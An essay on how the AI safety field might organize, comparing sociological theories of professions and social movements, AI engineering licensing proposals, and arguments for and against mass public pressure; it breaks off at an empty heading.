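# Should AI safety organize as a profession or as a social movement?

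## What is a profession, what is a social movement, and which is AI safety now?

AI safety is the research, evaluation, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm that could occur if people lost control of it. The field began with a few writers and small nonprofits in the early 2000s. Today more than a thousand people work in it full time, at AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities, and they disagree about how to organize. Some want a profession with standards, credentials and a code of conduct, like those in medicine. Others want a mass movement that puts public pressure on governments and companies, and some want both.

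Sociologists have studied professions and social movements for about a century, and they define both more strictly than most people do in ordinary speech. By their definitions, AI safety has some features of each but most closely resembles a less familiar type, the scientific/intellectual movement.

### The working parts of a profession

The sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, distinguished professions from other skilled work by who controls the work. In most jobs the customer controls it, by going elsewhere, or a manager does. In a profession the members themselves control recruitment, training and the work. The old crafts had that control too, so Freidson added that a profession's work must require abstract, formally organized knowledge, which recruits learn at a university from full-time teachers who belong to the profession. Because those teachers do not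 have to earn a living from practice, they have time for research. A profession can therefore produce its own innovations, whereas a craft has to fend off new methods that outsiders invent.

Long training is worth little unless it leads to a living, so the occupation needs some control over its labor market, through a near-exclusive right to certain tasks for people who can prove their training. An occupation cannot impose this near-monopoly itself, so it has to persuade the state to grant it. For that it needs an association that can speak for all practitioners and argue that the work matters, that bad work is dangerous, and that laypeople cannot tell good work from bad. Legislators will then want to know why they should trust a monopoly, and the association offers them a code of ethics and a procedure for disciplining members who break it. *Same same but different* (Salloch 2016) describes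 how 17 regional chambers of physicians in Germany judge their own members and can admonish, rebuke or fine them.

A profession is an occupation that uses specialized training, credentials, shared standards and discipline to control who may practice it, usually with legal backing. Freidson thought that professions' performance rarely, if ever, matches their claims, and that they keep their privileges for a long time anyway.

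### How an occupation becomes one

*The Professionalization of Everyone?* (Wilensky, 1964) compared the histories of 18 occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full time, someone founds a training school that sooner or later joins a university, practitioners form an association, and the association campaigns for legal protection and adopts a formal code of ethics. Newer occupations often took these steps out of order, which Wilensky attributed to ordinary struggles over power and status. His main conclusion was that very few of them would ever reach the authority of medicine or law.

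Part of the reason was the kind of knowledge an occupation has. If the knowledge is too general, laypeople think they already have it, and if it is too narrow and specific, someone can write it down as a routine. A strong claim to exclusive authority needs something in between, learned partly from books and partly under supervision. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called this the article's most original and subtle theme, and was surprised that other scholars had cited it far less than the article's measures and its summary of received ideas. He was also astonished by how many leaders of professional associations read the article and asked him to help them achieve professional status.

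Those leaders were pursuing what Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), called a professional project, an occupation's organized effort to win status and control of its work through training, qualifications, registration and regulation. Her book started from ill-paid architects who had told union organizers that joining a union was "unprofessional", even though their firms could lay them off from one day to the next. Larson wanted to know what they thought they had to protect. She argued that a profession makes expertise scarce by tying it to credentials it controls, and that its members exchange this scarce expertise for income and standing, which are also scarce. The credential has to come with a sheltered market, because otherwise no recruit would choose the longer and harder path.

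Larson has since become one of her own book's sharper critics. In *Professions Today* (2018), she wrote that she had treated each profession as a single actor with a plan, when in fact people had to work hard to produce that unity. She had also looked only at England and the United States, while in continental Europe the state often took the initiative and ran the examinations. She also pointed to later occupations, such as social work, planning and librarianship, whose members worked for large organizations from the beginning. They had training and a body of knowledge, but not the independence of a doctor in private practice. Larson does not think sociologists have settled whether to call these occupations professions.

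Freidson saw the same monopoly and defended it. His *Professionalism, the Third Logic* presented control by the workers themselves as an alternative to both the market and bureaucracy. His view and Larson's are closer than they seem, because the rule that keeps cheaper competitors out of medicine also lets a doctor refuse an instruction from a hospital manager who could not easily find a more obliging replacement. Anyone who hopes that a profession would make AI safety more independent is relying on this power to refuse, and has to expect some exclusion of competitors as well.

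Andrew Abbott's 1988 book on the system of professions shifted attention from single occupations to the contests between them. His central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognized claim to handle a certain kind of problem. *Boundary work and social closure*, a textbook chapter, summarizes his view that professions constantly compete over areas of expertise that are occupied, empty or just emerging. They compete by using abstract knowledge. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's argument that beauticians can obtain licenses and real estate agents can write an ethics code, but only an occupation with a system of abstractions can redefine its problems and take over new ones. Medicine took over alcoholism from clergy and magistrates in this way. The safety of AI systems is an emerging area in Abbott's sense, and machine-learning engineers, computer security specialists,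 auditors, lawyers and ethicists all have some claim to it.

A profession can also claim too much authority. German medical chambers have used their self-governing powers to rule on whether doctors may help a patient to die. Salloch argues that this oversteps their expertise, because knowing medicine does not make anyone an authority on whether suicide is permissible, and that such questions belong to open debate and democratic decision. In AI safety, specialists should judge whether a given test would detect a dangerous ability in a model, but they should not decide, at least not alone, how much risk a society should accept in order to have the model.

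### Registration, certification and licensing

People who call for "credentials" may mean any of three arrangements. Under registration, practitioners join an official list, usually without having to prove any skill, as home-improvement contractors do in Pennsylvania. Certification shows competence, but the law does not require it. Many American car mechanics are certified, but a garage may hire one who is not. Licensing makes a credential a legal requirement for certain work, such as practicing medicine.

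A mechanic without a certificate can look for a less demanding employer, but a physician without a license has to stop practicing. The encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel* attributes much of medicine's strength to the legal monopoly that licensing creates, which includes the privilege of admitting patients to a hospital. *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest* describes the accreditation of training programs alongside state licensing and certification by an association, and notes that professions have traditionally sought exclusive control of all three. Anyone proposing to license work on AI would have to specify which of these they mean and who could withdraw it.

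### Social movements and their resources

A social movement is people and groups acting together over time, largely outside official channels, to bring about or resist change. Sociologists long explained movements by grievances, arguing that people rise up when they feel wronged enough. The sociologists John D. McCarthy and Mayer Zald thought this explained too little, since grievances are nearly always plentiful but strong movements are rare. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), they asked where a movement gets its money, labor and facilities.

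McCarthy and Zald distinguished a social movement, which is a body of opinion in favor of some change, from the organizations that try to act on that opinion. They also distinguished adherents, who agree with the goal, from constituents, who give time or money to it, and bystanders, who do neither. Much of an organization's daily work consists of turning bystanders into adherents and adherents into constituents. Some constituents will benefit directly if the movement succeeds. Others, whom McCarthy and Zald called conscience constituents, give without expecting to benefit directly, and they often have more to give.

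Organizations that share a goal compete for the same donors, much as firms compete for customers, and the successful ones hire full-time staff. Their members may do little more than send a check. So a movement can fill up with paid professionals without becoming a profession. Suzanne Staggenborg later studied this development in the American pro-choice movement. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward disagreed with this picture, arguing in the same year that poor people's movements had made their gains through disruption and had lost force as their leaders turned to building organizations.

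A movement with many organizations usually has both moderate and extreme ones. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that the more extreme organizations do to the moderate ones. A group that blockades an AI company's offices may make a group that asks for outside audits look reasonable, or it may discredit both.

### Movements inside science

Some movements aim at what researchers believe and study. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, joined the sociology of ideas to the research on social movements in order to explain them. A scientific/intellectual movement is a collective effort to win acceptance for a research program against resistance from established scholars. It has a more or less coherent program that its core members consciously pursue. It is political, because a new program that succeeds takes jobs, money and attention from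 somebody. And it lasts for a limited time. Frickel and Gross offered four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status figures in a field are unhappy with the field's main tendencies.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as research funding, jobs, prestige, and rare equipment or data.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more it has of places where members meet possible recruits over a sustained period, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments.
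4. Its success depends on members' work in framing their ideas so that they fit the existing concerns of people in the field.

The evidence for these propositions is modest. Frickel and Gross drew them from case studies, including some of movements that failed, and did not survey such movements systematically. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of helpful conditions, and that the theory gives little detail on how particular institutions and funders produced particular results. The propositions can serve as a checklist, but a field that meets all four may still fail.

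People in AI safety noticed the theory early. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, published *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. Frickel said that the theory, in applied terms, was "something like a recipe" for expert collective action, though still under development. He also said that scientists are largely mistaken in liking to think that the best new ideas drive science. New ideas are necessary, but the ones that win have champions who build alliances. His example was the American climate debate, in which deniers of climate change saw this before the scientists did, organized first, and blocked policy for years. The example is also a warning, because good organization helped people who were wrong.

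### AI safety against the three lists

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, gives the best public headcount. McAleese listed 119 organizations, estimated the full-time workers at each, and arrived at about 1,100 people, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His figure for 2022 was about 400. These are one person's estimates, and a count by organization will miss academics who work on safety under another name. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the technical side kept growing at the 21% a year that McAleese calculated, it would have passed 700 people by autumn 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated more loosely in March that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

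Set beside medicine, the field has few of the parts of a profession.

| Part | Physicians | AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized knowledge | A long degree, then supervised practice | A young research literature and short fellowships |
| Control of entry | Medical schools and examinations | Employers and funders choose; there is no common test |
| Association | Bodies that speak for the whole occupation | Several societies and institutes, none with that standing |
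| Code of conduct | Written and binding | Company policies and voluntary pledges |
| Discipline | Boards can fine or suspend members | No body has such a power |
| Legal protection | A license to practice | None |

AI safety has taken two of the steps in Wilensky's sequence and part of a third. People do the work full time, and they have places to train. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit that runs a ten-week fellowship. For its autumn cohort, it advertised pay of $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). Researchers present safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. There is an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but membership is voluntary.

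MATS has become hard to get into. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished the application). MATS therefore filters who enters the field to some extent, but it falls well short of controlling entry, because anyone it rejects can still take a safety job if an employer will hire them. Other programs do not ask for a common qualification either. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, reports that most of the programs it lists require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

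Who selects people for AI safety work matters more than how strict the selection is. MATS fellows learn from mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as at independent groups, and companies decide whom to hire afterward. In Freidson's terms, this is largely control by management. He also observed that professionals have little say over their work when their clients are few, well organized and powerful. A study of Chicago lawyers found that those at large corporate firms had more prestige than neighborhood lawyers but less power over their clients. AI safety has a small number of large employers and funders, so even fully credentialed practitioners would start in the same position as the corporate lawyers. The danger is capture, in which those who fund a body, employ its members or join it steer it away from its purpose.

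Wilensky's test of knowledge gives a mixed result as well. The argument that AI could escape human control is simple enough for any newspaper reader to have a view on it, so a profession would find it hard to claim exclusive expertise. Much of the experimental work is specific enough for a newcomer to contribute within months. The judgment that lies between this general argument and the specific experiments, such as knowing when a reassuring test result means little, might support a profession. So far, people acquire that judgment mainly by working beside someone who has it.

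The field also has the parts of a movement. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!. For McCarthy and Zald, such support would be a resource, since unions and churches bring staff, meeting rooms and members who joined for other reasons. These groups also bring their own goals, and a teachers' union may care more about classrooms than about loss of control. Less than three weeks before the American midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favoring AI safety had become a major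 funding force. They added that the industry-backed committee Leading the Future, which had started with more than $100 million, took in no new donations in the latest quarter.

Frickel and Gross's list fits best, with one exception. The technical field has jobs, grants and access to computing. Its fellowships and conferences are the kind of meeting place described in their third proposition. Its members have also worked on framing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented the subject to machine-learning researchers as a matter of accidents and bad design, with experiments they could run. The exception is the first proposition. MIRI and its circle had little standing among AI researchers when they began, and the complaints of the most eminent AI researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became prominent only much later. High status seems to have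 helped AI safety grow after it had already emerged.

Frickel and Gross say that such movements end. If AI safety is one, its present form is temporary, and it is unclear whether it will become a profession, be absorbed into ordinary computer science, or join a wider public campaign.

### Three measures, and a choice of degree

We can compare these outcomes on three measures. Independence is the ability to reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing one's job, funding or access. Rigor is the degree to which a field tests its claims and drops those that fail. Influence is a change in laws, company decisions or public priorities that would not have happened without the field. Increasing one can reduce another. Access to an unreleased model may make a researcher's work more rigorous but also give the company that grants it power over what she publishes. A slogan that draws thousands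 of people to a protest may leave out the uncertainty that a careful paper would include.

AI safety can combine parts of a profession with parts of a social movement, because an occupation can have some features of a profession without the others. Beauticians, for example, have licenses but no body of theory, while university scientists work from theory without being licensed. Wilensky expected later occupations to mix professional and bureaucratic features, and their associations to be hybrids rather than pure trade unions or professional bodies. AI safety could certify the people who test models for dangerous abilities, write a code that protects those who report bad results, leave theoretical research open to anyone, and still have protesters outside AI companies' offices. Each of these choices has its own drawbacks for independence, rigor and influence, and each is a matter of degree.

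## What would a licensed or certified AI safety profession do?

The most detailed plan for licensing people who work on AI comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. She outlined it in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and developed it in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She argues that AI often does harm because someone engineered it badly or sold it too early. For example, during the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing the disease and predicting its course, some within four weeks. A review of 731 such systems found only five that had predicted well in studies with a low risk of bias. Sharma argues that errors this basic would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

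### Sharma's plan

The plan has seven parts, which Sharma expects to take years.

1. A statute makes a license a condition of building commercial AI. Sharma at first left open whether Congress or the states should pass it, and later argued for a federal license because AI products cross state lines.
2. The statute creates a licensing board made up of practicing engineers and members of the public.
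3. The board defines "building AI". Training a model would count. Sharma leaves it to the board to decide whether collecting training data or testing a model counts too, so that the definition can change without a new law. Academic research and open-source work would stay outside, just as a physician doing laboratory research is not practicing medicine.
4. Applicants complete an accredited education and prove their competence. Few AI degrees now require courses in safety, security or ethics, and Sharma would make them compulsory. The board would decide on examinations and work experience.
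5. The board and the professional associations write binding standards of practice. Her model is psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, trying out drafts in the field and inviting public criticism.
6. Disciplinary boards hear complaints from colleagues and the public. They can fine engineers, restrict their work, or suspend or revoke their licenses.
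7. Courts hear malpractice suits against individual engineers, including suits by injured people who never had a contract with them. Employers would probably pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for physicians.

Sharma argues mainly that a license would let an engineer refuse an employer. A hospital cannot order a physician to see twice as many patients a day if that would require malpractice. Similarly, if the profession prohibited the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. An engineer who refused would be protecting her own livelihood, and a company that overruled her would risk being liable itself. She could also take the license to another employer or use it to reassure investors in a company of her own. Licensing would give legal force to the power to refuse that Freidson defended.

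The oath in Sharma's title is the least important part of the plan, because an oath alone gives a manager no reason to back down. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who teaches ethics to mathematics students, considers a Hippocratic oath for his field "necessary, but not sufficient" in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Fordham reported that David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, mentioned Sharma's proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024.

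### Licensing builders or licensing checkers

Sharma would license AI engineers in general, but people in AI safety mostly study AI, test it or argue about how to govern it. Her exemption for research would leave much of the technical field unlicensed. People in the field also worry that a model might escape human control inside the company that trained it, before anyone sells it, and a rule about commercial products would apply too late to prevent that.

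A narrower profession of licensed safety specialists would consist of evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, and auditors, who check whether a company follows its own safety procedures. Most of the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's count would not need a license, because theorists and campaigners do not formally approve anything. The nearest comparison is the accountant who audits a company's books but does not prepare them, and whose power comes from being able to withhold approval.

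The narrower version, which licenses only the checkers, would be easier to set up, but it would not cover the early decisions that shape a system. Sharma considers it essential to reach those decisions, because users can often get around safeguards that a company adds at the end. The engineers who chose the data and trained the model would have no professional duty to the public, and the checkers would depend on them to know what to look for.

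### The evaluator's signature

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Friday. One of its evaluators needs two more weeks to finish testing whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her manager tells her to approve the model anyway.

An ordinary employee can object to a model's release, but company policy determines how much weight her objection has. Her manager can ask a colleague to approve the model, or change the policy so that nobody has to. She can resign, or go to a regulator or a newspaper. Whistleblower laws may protect her job if she reports a danger, but they do not stop the release.

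A voluntary certificate would give an AI safety worker a written rule to point to. Her association's code might forbid members to approve a model before they have finished the planned tests, and the association could withdraw the certificate of anyone who broke this rule. The company could still legally give the decision to someone without a certificate. The certificate would protect her only if somebody the company needs insisted on it, such as an insurer, a large customer or a government department that buys AI systems.

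If the law required a licensed person's signature, the company could not lawfully release the model on Friday without one. The manager could still fire or reassign the evaluator, but her replacement would be risking a license too. The replacement might have to explain to a disciplinary board, and perhaps to a jury, why they approved a model with two weeks of testing left.

Even then, her refusal works only if the law gets several details right. Someone has to write down which tests a model of this kind needs, or the manager can declare the testing finished. The company has to give the signer access to the model and all the results. Enough license holders also need income that doesn't depend on the same few companies, or the manager will eventually find one who signs everything.

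Sharma models the signature on civil engineering. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued afterward that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers instead held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants the same rule for whoever gives final approval to an AI product, covering everything from the choice of data to the last attempts to make the system misbehave. The rule establishes who is to blame for a failure, but the Kansas City walkway collapsed even though its design had an engineer's seal.

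A later accident gives some evidence that a signature can prevent harm. On September 13, 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, causing explosions and fires that killed one person and injured at least 28. They also damaged 131 structures, according to *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Crews had taken an old cast-iron main out of use without moving the lines that sensed the pressure, according to the trade magazine ENR. The NTSB concluded that the company would probably have noticed the omission if all its departments had reviewed the plans and a licensed engineer had sealed them, according to a summary by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the American licensing examinations. This finding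 concerns a thorough review and a seal together, and a seal without the review might have achieved very little.

### The exemption for industry

The NTSB then recommended that every state require a licensed engineer to approve gas projects. At the time, 31 states did not, according to *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* (CBS News). *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) describes a much wider exemption, in which nearly every state exempted federal employees and engineers who worked for industrial companies. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who wrote the paper, had led a task force on the subject for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Licenses were mainly for engineers who sold their services directly to the public or signed plans for a state agency. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers had one, compared with 10% of electrical engineers.

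The exemption is old. In *The History of Digital Ethics*, Müller (2022) notes that the American electrical and telephone industries obtained an exception from engineering licenses, and suggests that this helps explain why computer scientists seldom think of themselves as engineers bound by an engineer's ethics. If Congress copied existing engineering law, every large AI developer would fit the usual exemption, so an AI license would apply to independent consultants but not to the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sharma's statute would have to omit the exemption, which the companies would probably oppose.

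Engineers disagree about the exemption. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents license holders, wants to abolish it. In *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), it argued that someone in the chain of decisions should have an overriding duty to safety. The mechanical engineers' society ASME (2014) supported the exemption, partly because states had different rules on continuing education and did not readily accept one another's licenses. It was willing to reconsider if most states fixed these problems. A federal license for AI would avoid them.

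Opponents of the exemption often cite disasters. *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022) lists the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Challenger explosion, the Deepwater Horizon accident and several others, and notes that every organization responsible was exempt. But nearly all of American industry is exempt, so almost any list of industrial disasters would show the same pattern. A fair test would compare accident rates in similar firms with and without licensed engineers in charge. NSPE itself says that licensing every engineer would not prevent every failure.

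### When software engineers considered a license

Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and its licensing board asked the ACM to help with an examination. The board's representatives told an ACM panel that they wanted licensing to protect the public. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explains the ACM Council's position on licensing, the panel agreed that no test could identify people whose programs would never endanger the public. Programming had nothing like a building code, and programmers lacked the vocabulary to discuss whether a design was sound. The Texas license also covered only consultants, so it would not have reached the people who wrote safety-critical software inside companies.

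In May 1999 the ACM Council declared it premature to license software engineers. In June 2000 it left a joint committee with another society because it thought the committee had become too devoted to licensing. Some panel members had wanted to go ahead, hoping a license would help the field mature. The council feared that its involvement would persuade the public that engineers already knew how to make software safe.

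Knight and Leveson's task force unanimously reached a similar conclusion, but its objections were more practical. The general engineering examination tested fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied. Examiners took about three years to update a test, and computing changed faster than that. Lawsuits by failed candidates had pushed examiners toward multiple-choice questions, which are a poor way to judge whether someone can design a safe system. The task force also could not determine which of the designers, coders, testers and managers on a large project should need a license.

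David Parnas, one of the founders of software engineering as a discipline, disagreed. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), he argued that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories, so the reasons for licensing other engineers also applied to programmers.

Sharma answers the claim that a young field lacks standards by pointing out that no profession has complete ones, and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. Professions usually start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. This argument is partly convincing for AI engineering, where a board could already forbid, for example, selling a medical tool that nobody had tested on data from real patients. It is less convincing for the tests that matter most in AI safety, because researchers do not agree on how to show that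 a capable model lacks a dangerous ability or is not hiding one. The ACM's worry that a license might suggest knowledge nobody has is still reasonable there. The US National Research Council later proposed a similar criterion for computer security, based on whether an occupation's knowledge and skills were stable enough to professionalize.

Supporters of a software license eventually got an examination. NSPE, the engineering institute IEEE and the Texas board developed it with NCEES, and candidates could take it from 2013 (NSPE, 2018). It attracted 81 people in five sittings, and NCEES ended it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of the institute's American branch, partly blamed the general engineering examination, which candidates had to pass first and which many good programmers had not prepared for. The industry exemption also meant that most software engineers did not legally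 need a license, and employers did not ask for one. A difficult optional credential for AI evaluators could fail in the same way.

### Does licensing improve the work?

Most evidence on licensing comes from other occupations, and much of it is unfavorable. A 2015 White House review of American research found that most studies did not show better quality or safety from licensing, while licensing often raised prices. Quality is harder to measure than price, so the finding on quality is weaker. One exception is a study of early 20th-century America, which found that fewer mothers died in childbirth after states began to license midwives. Midwives' training varied widely then, and mistakes were often fatal, so excluding the worst practitioners could save lives.

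Sharma accepts part of the criticism. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and she calls the justifications for licensing hair braiders and massage therapists dubious. Cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She replies that critics generalize from such absurd cases, and that even the harshest critics accept licensing for some work, especially where customers cannot judge quality.

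This defense fits AI safety only partly. A patient cannot easily tell a good surgeon from a bad one, but a leading AI company can probably recognize a competent evaluator and may prefer an accommodating one. A license would therefore be useful mainly for giving evaluators a duty and the right to refuse, and much less as a signal of skill. That argues for an easy entrance requirement and strict discipline, the reverse of what many licensed occupations have. Sharma herself reports that American medical boards lack the staff and money to monitor doctors, even though doctors have used their control of licensing to limit entry.

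A shortage would hurt a field as small as AI safety. A long compulsory degree would exclude some of the people who now enter through short fellowships, and it would favor large companies, which can pay for training and wait for it. To prevent such abuses, Sharma would give the board as many members from outside the profession as from inside, fund it generously, publish its disciplinary proceedings, and let another agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. She adds that American antitrust law already applies to licensing boards that restrict competition without proper state supervision.

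### When the custom is careless

Malpractice law could also protect bad habits. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most tugs at the time did without them. But a malpractice jury may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice in the field, according to *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024). If every leading AI company stopped testing after a week, that would be the custom, and an evaluator who approved a model after a week of testing would have a good defense however much harm the model did.

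Sharma mostly regards this deference as an advantage. It protects careful engineers from juries that do not understand the technology, and it leaves room for minority views while the science is unsettled. To counter lax customs, she argues that the profession should write its standards in public and enforce them, and that the threat of lawsuits will make engineers more careful than the minimum requires. If a profession lets its standards slip, the courts can withdraw their deference, as they did with American doctors in the 19th century. However, that remedy is slow and comes only after people have been hurt.

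Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, preferred strict liability to malpractice for the time being. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Choi argues that courts should defer to custom when an occupation relies on judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides an essential service. He thought AI work did not yet meet the last condition, but that premise becomes weaker as more people come to depend on AI. Strict liability would give the company a financial reason to listen to the evaluator, but it would not let her stop the release. It also deters less when the possible harm is more than the company could pay for.

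Knight and Leveson worried about the opposite problem. They expected that juries and insurers would come to decide what counted as good engineering, and that an engineer might one day have to choose between the practice that was safest for the public and the one that was easiest to defend in court.

### When AI writes the code

Sharma argues for licensing engineers on the grounds that they shape AI. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. If only license holders could write a model's training code, companies would have to stop using AI to write it or have a person adopt the AI's code as their own. Engineers also lose bargaining power if a manager can give a task they have refused to an AI agent. Sharma's licensing board could redefine the work to let AI agents do some of it, much as states have let nurse practitioners do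 some of what only physicians once did, but a disciplinary board cannot punish an AI agent, which has no livelihood to lose.

A required signature would survive this change better. In construction, only the person who authorizes the plans needs a license, however many others worked on them, and the same rule could apply if most of the others were AI agents. But the signer has to understand what she signs, and no evaluator can read millions of lines of code, or the records of thousands of automated tests, before a release. She would have to rely on AI to check the work of AI, and the profession would need rules on which tools she may trust and how much of the evidence she must examine herself. If those rules were weak, the signature would give the company a person to blame but add little safety.

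### Credentials without a licensing law

Governments and associations have so far taken weaker steps. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for a profession of AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. The government planned to convene organizations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and certification or registration might follow. An evaluator can cite such a code, but it does not stop anyone else from selling the same service.

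ISACA, an international association of information-systems auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already held a recognized audit credential. ISACA can withdraw the certificate, but the former holder can still audit AI. The same year, the International Organization for Standardization issued a standard for the bodies that certify companies' management of AI. An accreditation authority can refuse or withdraw its approval of a certifying body that doesn't meet the standard. This is a stronger sanction than ISACA's, but the certifying bodies' audits examine how a company manages AI and do not establish whether a particular model is dangerous.

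Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies. The institute can propose standards for auditors but cannot force a company to let them in. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, another new organization, has no authority over who may do safety research.

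Knight and Leveson thought that voluntary certification could succeed only if most practitioners and employers accepted it, and earlier certificates for programmers had not gained that acceptance. A government could make acceptance more likely without a licensing law by buying only AI systems that a certified auditor had examined.

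## Why do some want a mass movement, and why do others oppose one?

Any binding rule for AI companies, such as a licensing law, has to get through a legislature that those companies lobby. Supporters of a mass movement think that experts cannot win or keep such laws by argument alone. Opponents think that a movement would end up asking for the wrong laws and would reduce the trust that experts now have.

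### The case for public pressure

For most of AI safety's history, people who worried about advanced AI have worked through established institutions, taking jobs at AI companies, advising governments or joining think tanks. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, criticized this approach in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), which called most of the field's advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The paper suggested that social movements might suit AI particularly well, because AI develops fast and unpredictably and raises many concerns at once.

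The insiders did get results. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (Key, 2025) lists the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and European lawmakers have delayed and slimmed down key parts of the AI Act, as the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points out.

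PauseAI has an explanation for why such gains are rare and do not last. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which da Rui and Fournes wrote for the group in mid-2026, describes a hypothetical expert who briefs a member of the European Parliament. The briefing convinces her, but she does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and her voters never write to her about AI. Something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants voters to write, even if their letters are clumsy. Since the expert supplies the argument, the letters only need to show how many people care enough to remember the issue at an election.

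Money is another reason to look for numbers. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee, started with more than $100 million, while PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Alex McCoy, a progressive organizer, told the newsletter Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allied itself with groups that have power of their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, names customers, workers, investors and voters as the people with the most leverage over large companies. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given millions of dollars to AI safety organizations.)

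Workers have already used that leverage. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab cites the Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI-written scripts and digital copies of performers. Google employees also protested Project Maven, which used AI in drone warfare, and the company withdrew from it. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, wants to apply the same pressure more widely and "make unsafe AI bad for business".

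Supporters add that the public is already on their side. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In an American poll by the AI Policy Institute, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. However, telling a pollster that you favor regulation takes no effort, and these figures do not show that anyone would change their vote over it.

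Anton Leicht, a policy writer and critic of the movement, provides the best evidence that public opinion can move American lawmakers. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht says in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that they did so because they believed ordinary voters genuinely opposed the ban. PauseAI's own article concedes that governments agreed to earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without strong public pressure, but argues that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep building AI.

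### Yudkowsky, Soares and the protests

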